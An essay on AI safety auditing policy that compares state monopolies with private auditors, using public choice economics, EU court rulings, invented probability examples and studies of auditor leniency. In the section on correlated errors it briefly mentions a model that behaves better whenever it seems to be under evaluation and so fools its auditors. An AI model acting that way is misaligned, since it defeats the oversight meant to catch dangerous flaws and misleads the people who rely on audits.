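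His remedy was to make the same assumptions about people wherever they work, which economists call behavioral symmetry. In *Behavioral symmetry*, Tilley, Brennan and Munger (2025) quote the broadcaster Alistair Cooke's summary of the idea, that politicians are "no different than the rest of us". Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan give the full argument in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of their 1985 book *The Reason of Rules*. If an economist assumes that merchants are selfish and officials are generous, then finds that government does better than the market, the economist can't tell whether the result comes from the institutions or from the flattering assumption about officials. Brennan and Buchanan conclude that the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to use different assumptions for merchants and officials.

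Brennan and Buchanan illustrate how to guard against dishonesty without claiming that everybody is a crook. In their example, a customer pays a builder a large sum in advance. The customer has checked the builder's reputation and expects honest work, but still has a lawyer draft the contract as if the builder were a rogue, because the contract exists to deal with that possibility. Legislators could draft an AI auditing law the same way, assuming that private auditors will please their clients if they can get away with it, and that public auditors will please whoever controls their budgets and careers.

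#### Real markets and ideal governments

The economist Harold Demsetz made a related complaint in 1969, when he distinguished two ways of judging a policy. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) quotes the passage at length. Under what Demsetz called the nirvana approach, an analyst compares an existing arrangement with an ideal one, finds a gap and declares the existing one inefficient. Under the comparative institution approach, the analyst compares arrangements that could exist and chooses the one likely to fall least short of the ideal.

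Demsetz was answering Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that private companies invest too little in research because it is risky, so the government or another body that doesn't seek profit should pay for it. Econlib's *Biography of Harold Demsetz* points out that Demsetz accepted that an ideal government might improve matters. He objected that Arrow had not shown that an actual government would.

Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, finds the same mistake in proposals for AI licensing and auditing. Supporters describe the risks of AI and the failings of AI companies, but do not explain why a government would handle those risks better. Zhang doubts that it would, because governments often lack technical expertise and react slowly. Zhang also warns against ignoring the costs of regulation and against judging AI against a world without risk. Zhang's example is a provision in China's 2023 rules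 on generative AI, which forbids so many outputs that a cautious chatbot would often apologize instead of answering.

In *Unequivocal Justice*, the philosopher Christopher Freiman turned the point into a dilemma. The book opens with the line "A perfect state is a pointless state", according to Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Chris Freiman's Unequivocal Justice* (2017). If everyone behaved justly, nobody would need a state to make them, but if people behave badly enough to need a state, some of them will behave badly while running it. Freiman is mainly attacking followers of John Rawls, who rejected lightly regulated markets as unjust. His favorite target is the argument that the state must even out incomes to stop the rich from buying political power. He replies that if the rich can buy that power, they can use it to block redistribution.

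A similar dilemma arises for AI. If frontier developers are rich enough to corrupt private auditors, they may also be rich enough to corrupt public ones, through lobbying, campaign donations or the promise of well-paid jobs. If they are not rich enough to corrupt public auditors, they may be unable to corrupt private ones either.

#### The same people under different rules

A defender of state auditing has a good answer, because people with the same motives behave differently under different rules. A private auditor who fails a model may lose a paying client, while a salaried official who does the same still gets paid. Brennan and Buchanan allow for such differences in behavior if the analyst can trace them to the rules rather than assuming them. Buchanan also concedes that people in political roles may act partly for what they see as the general interest, though he thinks ordinary incentives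 still matter.

The philosopher Andrew Cohen builds a fuller defense along these lines in a review of Freiman's book, *Unequivocal Justice*. Cohen suggests that people need referees and can deliberately create conditions that make referees behave differently from players. They can select people who are good at ignoring improper considerations, impose massive penalties for corruption, and teach the public to expect honesty. Cohen thinks Freiman would reply that selfish and ill-informed people also choose the referees and write the penalties. That is true, but the same kind of people would license private auditors or judge their contract disputes. If this objection ruled out trusting any referee, it would rule out private auditing as well as public auditing.

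The second premise is also unfair to some of the people it describes. Stein et al. and Leicht, for example, consider the staff and expertise that governments would need, and do not assume that Congress will get a capable agency just by asking for one. The charge of wishful thinking fits people who list the failings of private auditors without considering what governments would need to do the job.

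#### Ideal private auditors

The inconsistency objection is equally a problem for advocates of private governance. In The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Private AI Governance*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier describes state governments as prone to capture and reluctant to repeal bad laws. He describes technology companies as analyzing their decisions "methodically and relentlessly" and revising their policies quickly. Frazier admits that this picture is "rosy" and that companies may hide an approach that works well for the public but badly for the business, which is a large exception in an essay about whether companies can govern themselves.

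Zhang makes a similar mistake. After criticizing others for idealizing the government, Zhang predicts that AI companies under enough market pressure will make their systems safer "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously". But customers can't punish a danger until they notice it, which is hard when the failure is rare or harms people who never bought the product. Even Ball, who calls his own scheme imperfect, at one point compares a "demonstrably neutral" private body with an aggressive government regulator, though a neutral public body would be attractive too.

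Public choice economists have long had to guard against the same habit. Viktor Vanberg, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2026), writes that they compared real politics with an ideal, just as their opponents had done with markets. He adds that it was the opponents who treated such a comparison as reason enough to change the policy. According to Econlib's *Constitutional Democracy*, Brennan and Buchanan deny in *The Reason of Rules* any presumption that "simply because markets are imperfect, political processes will work better". The imperfections of politics likewise do not imply that markets will work better.

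If every auditor were honest and competent, it would hardly matter who employed them. The choice between public and private auditors matters only because both will sometimes fail, and it depends on how they fail and who would notice. Pessimism about both gives some support to having more than one auditor, since a single corrupt or incompetent one could then do less damage. But every extra auditor with access to a model's weights is another person who might leak them, so pessimism is also a reason to limit the number of auditors.

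### Version 3: oversight

1. No organization whose mistakes could do great harm should go without an outside audit.
2. A state auditor's mistakes could do great harm, by letting a dangerous model through or keeping a useful one off the market.
3. Under state-only regulation, nobody outside the state may audit the state auditor.
4. Therefore, state-only regulation exempts the state from the rule that it imposes on AI companies.

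One reply to this objection is that a democratic state already checks its agencies. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office audits agencies for Congress, and inspectors general within agencies look for waste and misconduct. Courts can strike down unlawful decisions. Congress can cut an agency's budget or question its director in public, and voters can replace the politicians who appointed the director.

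Molinari's history gives this reply some support. He writes that the English first obtained the right to bargain over taxes by sending delegates to the House of Commons. The rulers then corrupted the delegates by giving them government posts. But the public eventually won a reform of Parliament and, he says, a significant reduction in its burdens. In this account, the public improved its government even though it could not switch to another one.

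But these checks differ from what a competitor does. When Creekstone challenged the ban on its mad cow tests, the judges interpreted a statute and did not test the cattle themselves. Elections are even less precise, because few voters will choose a president over an error in an AI evaluation, even if they hear about it. A rival laboratory, by contrast, can rerun the evaluation the following week and publish a different answer.

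Courts and legislators also need someone to tell them when something has gone wrong. Suppose a state auditor clears a model, and a university laboratory then gets the model to explain how to make a pathogen more contagious. Under exclusive legal effect, the laboratory can alert the agency, a congressional committee or, with the dangerous details removed, the press. Under an activity ban, the laboratory would have to break the law to find the problem, and Congress might not hear of it until after an accident.

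The third premise is therefore true of an activity ban but false of exclusive legal effect. It is partly true of reserved access, because outsiders can't check conclusions that rest on classified material or on a model's inner workings.

Competition inside the public sector can fill part of that gap. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore both design nuclear weapons for the United States, and each reviews the other's work. A government could likewise give two of its agencies access to the same AI model and have them test it separately. The UK AI Security Institute, which doesn't answer to the American government, can also test models that CAISI has tested. Two agencies under one president may share blind spots or receive the same political instructions, so their checks on each other are weaker than an independent laboratory's would be, but still better than having one agency review its own work.

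#### Who audits the last auditor?

Taken literally, the first premise is a problem for every proposal, including Ball's, because each auditor would need another auditor and the chain would never end. In Ball's scheme, the private regulators audit the developers and the commission audits the private regulators, but he names no auditor for the commission. He relies on its mixed membership and narrow powers to keep it honest. A defender of state-only auditing could propose the same safeguards for a state auditor.

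A more sensible premise would be that no organization should be the only judge of its own work. This does not require a final authority. An agency can check a developer while a court reviews the agency, legislators set the court's budget, and journalists investigate all of them. Each needs somebody who is able to discover its mistakes and free to report them. A state auditor could meet this standard if outsiders can rerun its tests or, where secrecy prevents that, if a separate public body can. An activity ban makes the standard much harder to meet because it removes most of the people who could check the auditor's work.

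### What an inconsistency proves

Suppose someone opposes state monopolies in general, wants one for AI auditing, and cannot name a difference between the cases. A critic who points out this inconsistency has shown that at least one of the two positions has to change, but not which one.

The economist Ronald Coase explored this situation in *The Market for Goods and the Market for Ideas* (1974), a short paper about free speech. He noticed that many American intellectuals thought the government was competent and well-intentioned when it regulated food or cars, but clumsy and dangerous when it tried to regulate speech. They also thought people needed help to choose their groceries but could choose between economic theories on their own.

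Coase found an early example in John Milton, who attacked the licensing of books in 1644. Milton expected the licensers to be ignorant or corrupt, and trusted readers to recognize the truth. He also blamed the licensing system partly on booksellers who wanted to protect their monopolies. Coase thought this account was too one-sided to be convincing.

Coase said that if the government is as incompetent as people assume when the subject is speech, it should leave goods alone as well. If it is as capable as they assume when the subject is goods, it should regulate speech more. If the truth lies somewhere in the middle, it should regulate goods less and perhaps speech more. Consistency alone doesn't determine which of these is right, so Coase left the choice to his colleagues.

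Someone who accepts private auditors for company accounts but wants only officials to audit AI could likewise either let private firms audit AI or call for the state to take over the auditing of accounts. A government that banned private safety tests on beef, drugs and AI would be consistent, but Creekstone still couldn't test its own beef.

They could also keep both positions and explain the difference. Coase wanted people to use the same approach in every market, but he did not expect it to produce the same policy for soap, housing and books, because the same considerations carry different weight in each. A company's accounts rarely contain anything that would help an attacker make a weapon, but the results of some AI evaluations might. If that difference is large enough, it is consistent to treat the two kinds of audit differently.

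Exposing someone's motives doesn't settle whether they are right, either. Coase suspected that intellectuals favored free speech partly because they made their living from it, but he acknowledged the objection that a doctrine can be sound even if its supporters profit from it. Likewise, AI companies that support private auditing and officials who want a larger agency can be right even if they stand to gain, though their interests are a reason to check their arguments carefully.

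The inconsistency objection therefore shifts the burden of argument to advocates of exclusion, but it does not prove that exclusion is wrong. It does defeat some popular arguments for a state monopoly. The claim that AI safety is too important to leave to private companies is weak, since food and medicine are important too, and private laboratories test both. A more promising argument is that developers pay their auditors, but companies also pay the accountants who audit their books. An advocate of exclusion who relies on this argument has to explain why the problem is worse in AI, or be willing to ban private accounting audits as well.

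## What an advocate of exclusion has to prove

An advocate of exclusion can answer the inconsistency objection by pointing to something special about AI auditing. But whatever it is has to justify keeping other people out, which takes more than a reason for the state to get involved. The advocate has to establish five claims:

1. Need: somebody should audit AI systems for safety.
2. Private failure: private auditors would do the job badly, in a way the advocate can specify.
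3. State advantage: a real state auditor, with the staff and budget it is likely to get, would do better.
4. Value of exclusion: keeping others out achieves something that the state could not achieve by running its own tests, requiring private ones and supervising the people who do them.
5. Net benefit: that gain is worth more than the liberty and safety it costs.

Exclusion can be a mistake even if the first three claims are all true. Similarly, a town whose bookshops sell no children's books has a good reason to open a library, but not yet a reason to close the bookshops.

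### Where most arguments stop

Most arguments for regulating AI begin with its dangers. If a model could help someone make a nerve agent, somebody should probably check it before release, but the danger alone doesn't establish who should do the checking.

Even the need for a particular audit can't be assumed. Zhang recounts another part of Demsetz's dispute with Arrow, who had treated the absence of certain risk-sharing contracts as a shortcoming of markets. Demsetz replied that the contracts might be missing because they would cost more to sell than they were worth. Likewise, an audit that nobody buys might not be worth its price. This argument is weaker for AI safety, though, because the developer pays for the audit while much of the benefit goes to other people.

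An advocate of exclusion has to specify how private auditors fail, because different failures have different remedies. If auditors go easy on the developers who choose them, an agency can assign the auditors instead. If auditors cannot see a developer's records, a law can require access. If they are incompetent, a licensing body can deny them licenses. If an advocate says only that private auditors want to make money, readers cannot tell whether these milder remedies would work.

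Stein and colleagues make one of the more careful cases for a state advantage. When outsiders could suffer great harm, the risks are very uncertain, a developer's claims are costly to check and the information is highly sensitive, they want an auditor whom the developer has not chosen. But that auditor can be either a public body or a private specialist whom a public body appoints. They suggest that a specialist who depends on the government for the next appointment has a reason to do good work, while one who depends on the developer has a reason to be lenient. Their argument therefore supports independence from the developer, which a government can get without excluding private auditors.

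They also describe how the division of labor changes. In aviation, medicine and some kinds of cybersecurity, public bodies used years of access to learn what to look for and wrote more standardized guidelines. Private auditors gradually took over some of the work. If AI auditing follows the same path, a good reason for exclusion today might not last.

The value of exclusion is harder to establish, because the advocate has to compare a state monopoly with a state auditor that works alongside private ones. According to the German agriculture ministry's page *Controls in organic farming*, EU law on organic food lets a country use only government inspectors or supervise private ones, and Germany has 17 approved inspection bodies supervised by 16 regional authorities. Someone who wanted Germany to switch could check whether countries with only government inspectors catch more fraud. AI auditing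 is too new for such a comparison, so an advocate has to reason about what exclusion would change.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has one serious flaw, which a state auditor finds with probability 0.7 and a private auditor with probability 0.5. All the numbers in this example are invented, but these two strongly favor the advocate's case because they make the state clearly the better auditor.

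If both auditors examine the model and either one's finding counts, the flaw goes undetected only when both miss it. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Adding the private auditor therefore raises the chance of finding the flaw from 0.7 to 0.85, even though it is the weaker of the two. Excluding it helps detection only if doing so raises the state auditor's own rate above 0.85, which means cutting its misses by more than half, from 30% to below 15%.

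#### When the developer can choose

Now suppose that a developer needs only one audit and can choose the auditor. A developer that wants to hide the flaw will pick the private auditor, and the chance of finding it falls to 0.5. If the state's finding has exclusive legal effect, meaning that only it can permit release, the chance rises to 0.7. It can approach 0.85 if private auditors keep testing and the state acts on what they report.

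A developer that can try again after a failure does even better by going to the state auditor first and, if it fails there, to the private one. The flaw then stops the release only if both auditors find it, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Adding a second auditor has made the public less safe, because a pass from either one is enough for release.

In a similar case in Italy, a food-testing laboratory needed accreditation, an official statement that a laboratory is competent to do its tests. The national accreditation body refused, so the laboratory obtained a certificate from an American accreditor, according to Noerr's *ECJ prohibits “accreditation shopping” in third countries* (2021). The region of Sicily would not accept the certificate. In *Analisi G. Caracciolo srl v Regione Siciliana* (2021), the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld the rule behind Sicily's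 refusal, under which each member state has a single accreditation body. The EU legislature had adopted the rule partly because it feared that competition would commercialize accreditors, which it called "the last level of control". The rule excludes foreign accreditors even if they are equally qualified, according to *CJEU Case C-142/20 / Judgment* (2021) from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA).

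This is probably the best precedent for the claim that exclusion itself can be valuable. Even an equally competent second accreditor could do harm by giving rejected laboratories somewhere else to go. But the monopoly covers only the body that approves laboratories, and the laboratories can be private and compete with one another. The closest AI equivalent is a single public body that licenses auditors, as in Ball's scheme or the FRONTIER Act. The rule also has a drawback, as the law firm Noerr points out, because laboratories now depend on a good relationship with their national accreditor and can avoid this only by moving their registered office abroad.

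#### Correlated errors

Two auditors who use the same public tests tend to miss the same flaws. A model that behaves better whenever it seems to be under evaluation may fool both. If the private auditor finds only flaws that the state auditor also finds, it adds nothing, and the combined detection rate stays at 0.7.

In an intermediate case, the private auditor finds a fifth of the flaws the state misses. The combined rate is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, so exclusion has to beat 0.76 instead of 0.85. The private auditor's overall success rate matters less than its success with the flaws the state misses. An auditor with a rate of 0.3 could be more useful than one with 0.6 if it used unusual methods that caught more of those flaws.

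Correlation also makes shopping around less harmful. If the state also finds every flaw the private auditor finds, a developer that tries both auditors gets caught half the time, compared with 35% when their errors are independent. When auditors are nearly identical, a government therefore benefits less from adding more of them, but letting developers choose among them also does less harm.

#### Scarce staff

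An advocate might argue that good testers are rare and that private firms are keeping them from the state. Stein and colleagues estimate that investigating a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. If a ban sent the private auditor's best people to the state and raised the state's rate to 0.8, the state auditor would improve, but the public would still be worse off than with the original pair at 0.85.

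The state could also hire those people by paying them more. If the state's chance of finding the flaw rises to 0.8 and the private firm's falls to 0.3 as it loses staff, together they find it with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86. A ban does better only if it brings the state many more testers than higher pay would. Under a ban, some testers might instead leave the field or work for AI developers, which can usually outbid a government.

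Staff shortages also limit how many models the state can test. Suppose 100 models each have a serious flaw, and the state has enough staff to examine 60 of them and finds 42 flaws. If private auditors examine the other 40 models and find 20 more, the total is 62. Under an activity ban, the state would need enough staff to examine 89 models to match that total at the same detection rate.

#### False alarms

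Auditors also make the opposite mistake of reporting a serious flaw that isn't there. Suppose the state does this for 10% of sound models and the private auditor for 20%, again with independent errors. If either can block a release, the chance of blocking a sound model is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, compared with 0.10 if the state is the only auditor. Blocking fewer sound models is an advantage of having only one auditor.

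The state can keep most of that advantage by treating private findings as tips to check before it acts. Suppose that when a private auditor reports a flaw the state had not found, the state's check confirms it 90% of the time if the flaw is real and 25% of the time if it is not. The table compares the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Chance of stopping a flawed model | Chance of stopping a sound model |
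|---|---|---|
| State auditor alone | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Developer picks the private auditor | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Developer may try both and needs one pass | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Either auditor can block release | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| State decides, after checking private findings | 0.835 | 0.145 |

Which arrangement is best depends on how common flaws are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are flawed. Compared with the state auditor alone, giving both auditors a veto stops 15 more flawed models and 162 more sound ones, or about 11 sound models for each extra flawed one. Letting the state check private findings reduces this to three. Delaying 11 sound models to stop a flawed one may be justified if the flaw could kill thousands of people, but delaying even three may not be if the flaw makes a chatbot sometimes insult its users.

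#### Leaks

Finally, a private auditor with access to a model's weights might leak them. If one model in ten is flawed, adding the private auditor catches about 15 more flaws per 1,000 models. If each of its audits has a 1% chance of causing a leak, it also causes about 10 leaks. The auditor is still worth having if a leak does as much harm as a missed flaw, but not if a leak does twice as much.

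This can be a good argument for reserving access to the weights, but it doesn't justify excluding a tester who uses the same public chatbot as everyone else and never holds anything secret.

### How EU courts test state monopolies

In *Höfner and Elser* (1991), the European Court of Justice had to decide whether a government may keep a service, in this case recruitment, to itself. Germany had given its Federal Employment Office the exclusive right to match workers with employers. Anyone else who did so could be fined, though the office tolerated some headhunting for executives. Two headhunters, Höfner and Elser, found a candidate for sales director at Macrotron, but the company turned the candidate down and refused to pay them. A German court considered their contract void because the law forbade their work, and asked the European court whether EU law allowed the monopoly.

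The European court held that creating a monopoly is not unlawful in itself, but a government breaks EU competition law if the monopolist cannot avoid abusing its position. One form of abuse is limiting a service at the expense of the people who need it. A government is therefore in breach when the state provider is "manifestly incapable of satisfying demand", national law bans private suppliers and voids their contracts, and the restriction could affect trade between member states.

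A state AI auditor with enough staff to examine only 60 of 100 models would fail this test if private auditors were ready to examine the other 40 but the law forbade them to. The government could solve the problem by letting private auditors examine those models. German law already allowed the employment office to entrust some recruitment to others in exceptional cases.

"Demand" can mislead here, though. A company looking for a sales director wants a good one, but an AI developer may want an audit that is quick and easy to pass, which a state auditor should refuse to provide. A better measure would be the share of high-risk models that get a thorough audit before release. A shortage of audits keeps useful models off the market under exclusive legal effect, but it results in untested models going on sale under an activity ban that leaves release to developers.

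#### Would the rule apply to an AI auditor?

The legal rule might not apply to every state auditor, because EU competition law covers only "undertakings", meaning bodies engaged in economic activity. The employment office was one even though it charged no fee, partly because private firms could do the same work and sometimes had. But RvA's *Dutch Accreditation Counsil satisfied with European Court of Justice ruling* explains that the court does not regard national accreditation bodies as undertakings, since they carry out a public activity without seeking profit. The RvA is the Dutch accreditor and holds one of these monopolies, so it has an interest in the ruling.

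A government cannot make testing an official function merely by regulating it closely. Italy made a similar argument about private firms that certify construction companies for public contracts. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 16 June 2015* (2015) repeated the Court's earlier finding that these firms do not exercise official authority. They compete for business, check companies against criteria set by law, and work under state supervision without decision-making powers of their own. An AI auditor who checks whether a developer followed a written standard closely resembles these firms, while a public body that decides which auditors may operate is more like an accreditor. The precedents therefore give more support to a state monopoly on licensing than to one on testing.

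#### The gambling cases

Most German states had monopolies on sports betting and lotteries, which they defended as a way to prevent addiction. In *Markus Stoß* (2010), a European Court of Justice case, local agents for foreign bookmakers challenged these monopolies. One of the German courts hearing the cases doubted that a monopoly was necessary, since a state could instead license and supervise private firms.

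The European court gave the states considerable freedom. A government may reasonably think it has more influence over a body it controls than over private firms it only supervises. It must give a court evidence that the restriction is proportionate, but it does not have to complete a study before passing the law. A monopoly does not become unlawful just because foreign websites are hard to stop. By this reasoning, an American ban on private AI testing would not fail merely because a laboratory in Toronto could test the same chatbot.

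However, the monopoly had to pursue its aim "in a consistent and systematic manner", and the German monopolies struggled to meet this requirement. They advertised their lotteries heavily. In *Carmen Media*, which the European Court of Justice decided the same day, a German court had found that the number of casinos rose from 66 to 81 between 2000 and 2006. The authorities had also relaxed the rules on slot machines. Casino games and slot machines were both more addictive than sports betting. The European court said different games could have different rules, but that national judges could reject a monopoly if the authorities were undermining its purpose through their policies on other games.

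Asking whether a government undermines its own reason for excluding private auditors is a more precise test than the inconsistency objection. A government may reserve AI audits for officials and leave accounting audits to private firms if the two carry different risks. But it would undermine its reason if it excluded private auditors to keep dangerous capabilities secret, then let developers give hundreds of contractors the same access. It would also do so if it claimed that only officials would be strict enough, then ordered them to speed up approvals so that domestic companies could beat foreign rivals. It would have a similar problem if it audited public chatbots carefully but ignored the more capable models that companies use internally.

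Raising money can also become the real purpose of a state monopoly. In *Markus Stoß*, the European Court of Justice accepted that gambling revenue could pay for good causes, but only as a side benefit of the restriction. A state auditor that depended on application fees would raise the suspicion that it was keeping competitors out to protect its income.

The gambling cases are in one way a poor model for AI. A monopolist tends to supply less than competing firms would, which suits a government that wants people to bet less because it is fighting addiction. But a government worried about AI has no reason to want fewer safety tests. An advocate who borrows the court's argument about control still has to explain why losing private testing would not defeat the purpose of exclusion.

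### Who bears the burden of proof?

Nobody knows the real values of the probabilities in the worked example. If the evidence for exclusion is inconclusive, the outcome may depend on which side has to prove its case.

The American philosophers Joel Feinberg and Gerald Gaus both put the burden of justification on the person who wants to coerce. In *Harm to Others* (1984), Feinberg argued that a legislator choosing between imposing a duty on people and leaving them free should, other things being equal, leave them free. Good reasons can defeat this presumption, and preventing harm to others is one of the best. Gaus held that people owe others a justification for interfering with them, but not for acting as they choose. He also held that a rule is justified only if each reasonable person who has to obey it has enough reason to accept it.

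By Gaus's standard, a safety researcher who would have to stop testing must have a reason to accept a ban on private testing, however convenient officials find it. She might accept being kept away from a model's weights if she agreed that a leak could be disastrous, but it is harder to see why she should accept a penalty for counting how often a public chatbot refuses dangerous requests.

#### Markets already rest on law

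Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel challenge this starting point in *The Myth of Ownership* (2002), a book about taxation. They argue that pre-tax income can't serve as a neutral baseline for judging taxes, because it wouldn't exist without a legal system that enforces contracts and defines property, and taxes pay for that system. They therefore reject the common idea that people own their pre-tax income and the government then takes some of it away.

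A market in AI audits depends on law in the same way. Courts enforce the auditor's contract and protect the developer's trade secrets. Under some American proposals, the law would also create demand by requiring audits, or make a certificate valuable by giving it weight in a lawsuit. If the state declines to give a private firm's certificate legal effect, the firm has little basis for claiming that the state has invaded its natural liberty.

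This reply supports exclusive legal effect well and reserved access to some extent, but it gives less support to an activity ban. Publishing a newspaper takes place within a legal system, and most people still want a strong reason before the state forbids it. The same is true of asking a chatbot questions and telling people the answers. The reply also doesn't make exclusion the default. If no arrangement is natural, an advocate still has to show that a state monopoly would work better than the alternatives.

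#### Catastrophic risk

The other reply is that the presumption should change when a mistake could kill many people. Feinberg himself thought that the graver a possible harm is, the less likely it has to be before the state may prohibit conduct that risks it. Drug companies already have to prove that a product is safe and effective before selling it. If an AI model might help someone start a pandemic, it seems reasonable to ask its developer for similar proof, and to keep the model off the market when the evidence is unclear.

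But the burden then falls on the developer who wants to release the model, and not automatically on the researcher who wants to check it. Feinberg also thought that people should accept more risk from more valuable activities, and finding dangerous flaws is valuable.

Precaution can also count against exclusion. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a rule against taking any serious risk gives no guidance when both acting and not acting are risky. In the worked example, a ban that left the state auditor catching 70% of flaws would double the share that escape, from 15% to 30%. The ban could still be the cautious choice if private testing caused enough leaks, but the advocate would need to show that it did.

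Once an activity ban was in force, it would be hard to tell whether the ban had been the cautious choice, because there would be no new private findings to compare with the state's.

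## Conflicts of interest when developers choose and pay their auditors

Anyone who argues that the state should exclude private auditors has to show that they would fail in a specific way. The best candidate is the conflict of interest in the developer-pays model, in which the developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Researchers who studied similar arrangements in factory audits, vehicle inspections and bond ratings mostly found that auditors were lenient with their customers.

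The argument for exclusion runs as follows:

1. Developers choose and pay their auditors.
2. Auditors want repeat business.
3. A developer that needs a pass prefers a lenient auditor to a strict one.
4. Competition therefore moves business from strict auditors to lenient ones.
5. Outsiders bear most of the harm from a bad audit, and they neither choose the auditor nor see how it did the work.
6. Therefore, private auditors will pass models they should fail, and the state should do the work alone.

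Even without a bribe, an auditor who must decide whether a borderline result is serious may find it easier to decide in the client's favor.

Some simple arithmetic shows what drives the auditor's choice. Let *V* be the profit an auditor expects from keeping a client, and *d* the amount by which an honest fail raises the chance of losing that client. Let *q* be the chance that somebody catches a lenient audit, and *L* what the auditor then loses. An auditor who cares only about money will be lenient when

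*d* × *V* > *q* × *L*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a client is worth $20 million to its auditor and a failing result raises the chance of losing that client by 50 percentage points. Reporting the failure honestly then costs the auditor $10 million on average. An auditor caught being lenient would lose $60 million of business, but if the chance of getting caught is only 5%, leniency costs $3 million on average. A government can make honesty the less costly choice without using officials as auditors, either by making the auditor's future work depend less on the client or by raising the chance of detection above one in six.

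### Regulatory markets

The best-known proposals for private AI oversight let developers choose their auditors but try to stop the auditors from competing on leniency. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Johns Hopkins legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describe a five-step system that would regulate AI developers, including Anthropic.

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
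2. Private regulators apply for licenses and show that their methods achieve those outcomes.
3. The government requires companies to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and can switch.
4. The regulator sets requirements for its clients and monitors them. It can also fine them if the government has authorized it to.
5. The government audits the regulators and keeps measuring the outcomes. A regulator that falls short can lose its license.

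Hadfield and Clark expect regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because all licensed regulators must achieve the same outcomes. They also hope the market will attract investment in better tools. For example, a regulator of self-driving cars might use machine learning to find dangerous driving patterns in the vehicles' data.

Regulatory markets should work best when failures are frequent enough to count. Cars crash often, so a lenient regulator would soon have worse figures than its rivals. A pandemic started with an AI model's help might happen once or never. Until it did, a regulator that had passed ten dangerous models would have the same record as a careful one. Hadfield and Clark would also allow the government to set a principle instead of a number, but whether a model satisfies a principle is easier to dispute than how many cars crashed. They do not expect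 regulatory markets to suit every case.

### A voluntary market with a collective penalty

In Ball's voluntary version, developers join in exchange for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Each developer picks a private regulator, which publishes safety and security standards, certifies the developer and audits it once a year.

The protection does not cover what the developer itself does, such as losing control of a model it was using internally. A developer that is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent also loses the protection. The private regulator can withdraw the protection from a client that breaks its standards.

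The safeguard against leniency is that the public commission can revoke a negligent regulator's license. Revocation ends the protection of all the regulator's clients, including careful ones. Ball calls this a "blunt instrument" and intends it to be one, so that the commission will use it only for serious misconduct.

The drawback is that a regulator could be mildly lenient for years without risking its license. Suppose the commission learned of leniency only through accidents, and one lenient audit in a hundred led to an accident. The auditor in the earlier example would then lose an average of $600,000 by being lenient, far less than the $10 million it could save. Most of the deterrent would therefore have to come from the commission's own audits. Officials would probably find it easier to impose smaller penalties, such as fines, than to revoke a license.

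Ball also expects private regulators to hire people from the AI industry, who may own shares in the companies they oversee. He suggests that the law could require staff to sell those shares, keep recent industry employees off the regulators' boards, or limit the proportion of staff with industry experience. These rules would reduce personal conflicts of interest, but the regulator would still depend on fees from the companies it oversees.

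### Factory audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has had a rule similar to Ball's collective penalty since 1996. Factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit, and many hire and pay a private firm to do it. The rules are strict on paper. Auditors must be recertified every two years and can't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. If an auditor files inaccurate reports, the regulator can decertify it and void its reports for other factories.

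These rules did not produce honest audits. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and barely reviewed them, so auditors had little reason to fear the penalties.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose about half of them at random and made four changes:

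- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

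Where factories still chose their own auditors, the auditors reported that 93% met the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from their boilers. The engineers rechecked the same chimneys and found 59% over the limit. The auditors' figures clustered just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a factory met the standard. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both systems at once reported higher pollution readings under the new one. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

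The factories responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories improved most. They had reason to worry about an honest report, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the factories.

The trial cannot show which change mattered most, because the factories received all four at once. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would gain from a reputation for leniency even with rechecks. Without rechecks, a factory could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. And if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring, even an independent auditor would be tempted to invent the numbers.

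### Vehicle emissions tests

Vehicle inspection in New York resembles a small regulatory market. Drivers must buy an emissions test but can choose among state-licensed garages. The state fixes the price, so garages cannot compete on price. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examines 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010 to see whether garages competed by being lenient instead.

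They found that each additional garage within 0.2 miles led garages to pass about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The effect is small, and because the study is observational, some other feature of crowded neighborhoods could explain part of it. But the other results fit well with garages being lenient to keep customers. Nearby competitors made no such difference at garages that tested only their own organization's vehicles and had no customers to lose. The effect was clear for cars built before 2001, whose tests were easier to manipulate, and almost absent for newer cars. It was also stronger at recently opened garages than at established ones.

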